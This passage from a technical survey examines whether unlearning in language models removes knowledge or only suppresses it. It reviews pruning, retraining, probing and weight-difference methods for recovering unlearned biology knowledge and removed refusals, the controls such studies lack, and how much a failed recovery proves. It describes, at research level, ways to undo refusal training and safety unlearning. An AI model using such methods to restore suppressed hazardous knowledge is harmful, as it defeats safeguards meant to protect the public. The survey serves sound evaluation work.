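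An equivalent of Deeb and Roger's test for pruning would use some of the facts to choose which weights to delete, then test the model on the others. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on refusals, using 420 harmful instructions to choose the weights and 100 different ones to test the model. But all of their instructions call for the same response, a refusal, so the result shows that the deletions generalise to new requests, not that separate facts survived.

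Deleting an equal number of random weights tests whether any damage of that size would bring the answers back. The random weights should be similar in size to the chosen ones and spread across the layers in the same way, or the comparison will understate the damage. For low-rank changes, Ponkshe and colleagues used two versions of this control, one with random directions from the real weight difference and one with the leading directions of a random matrix.

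The next table shows which controls the seven cases have. A dash means that no such control is known.

| Case | Separate data for choosing and testing | Random change | Model that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | Any string tests the same procedure | – | – |
| Toxicity in GPT-2 | Yes, comments and then prompts | – | – |
| Refusals in Llama 2 | Yes, 420 and 100 instructions | Yes, and Qi and colleagues added one on newer models | – |
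| Biology in Zephyr, pruning | Partly, texts and then questions on the same topics | – | – |
| Invented authors | Not needed, since size alone decides | – | – |
| Biology in Zephyr, $\Delta W$ | Yes, the directions come from the weights alone | Only in a related student project | – |
| Image generators | Not needed, since the method uses no images | Partly, true sizes with random signs | – |

The last column is empty. This matters most for the pruning of Zephyr, because the scores came from text on the tested subject, and much less for the image generators, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the missing weights without any pictures. For the invented authors, the control would take minutes, because it only requires pruning the reference model.

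### When nothing comes back

If pruning restores nothing, how much that tells us depends on how often pruning finds knowledge that is really there. Call that probability $s$, and suppose that pruning never restores knowledge that is gone. A failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the knowledge has been removed by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Suppose someone initially gives removal a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If $s$ is 0.5, one failure raises that probability to 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. If $s$ is 0.1, one failure raises it only to about 22%.

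A model known to retain suppressed knowledge can help estimate $s$. Zephyr trained only to refuse is such a model, and pruning recovered 62% of its lost accuracy on biology but 1% on cybersecurity. Two results are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a failed recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The same caution applies to models trained with newer methods such as SSIUU, which may have fewer inhibitors for pruning to remove.

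Deeb and Roger built a stricter example of hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it knew 98% of them. They froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep others, which lowered accuracy on the hidden ones to 35%. The answers had to be in the first half, because nothing there had changed. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the remaining hidden ones back to 83%. A pruning study could use the same setup to check that its method works before applying it to a model that may or may not still contain the knowledge.

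Their method can still fail if a model suppresses each fact in a different place, since undoing the suppression of some facts would then leave the rest suppressed. Pruning with held-out facts would have the same weakness. One could find the separate inhibitors by scoring the weights on all the facts, but then no held-out facts would be left for checking that the deletions hadn't supplied the answers.

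This may be relevant to one exception. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to the 31.2% for a model that never saw them, so these methods may have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse. Benchmarks of invented facts, including TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

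A recovery attempt can also fail because it uses the wrong format. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* compared a model unlearned on multiple-choice questions with one unlearned on full texts. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched the unlearning data. Someone who doesn't know how a developer unlearned a topic could easily choose the other format and recover little of the knowledge.

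Using several different tests makes it less likely that all of them miss the same knowledge. *Suppression is not Deletion* trained code-writing models to stop using outdated library functions, then tested them in two ways. Linear probes could still distinguish the outdated functions from the current ones in every unlearned model, about as well as in the original. A small amount of fine-tuning also made the models use the outdated functions again, in two model families and with two libraries. The agreement between the tests is more convincing than either result alone, because a probe can learn a distinction that the model never uses and fine-tuning can teach the model something new.

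Barez and colleagues point out that existing tests can give only probabilistic guarantees of removal, whereas privacy law treats data as either deleted or not. The best a developer can do is report which recovery methods failed and how well the same methods worked on a model known to contain hidden knowledge of the same kind.
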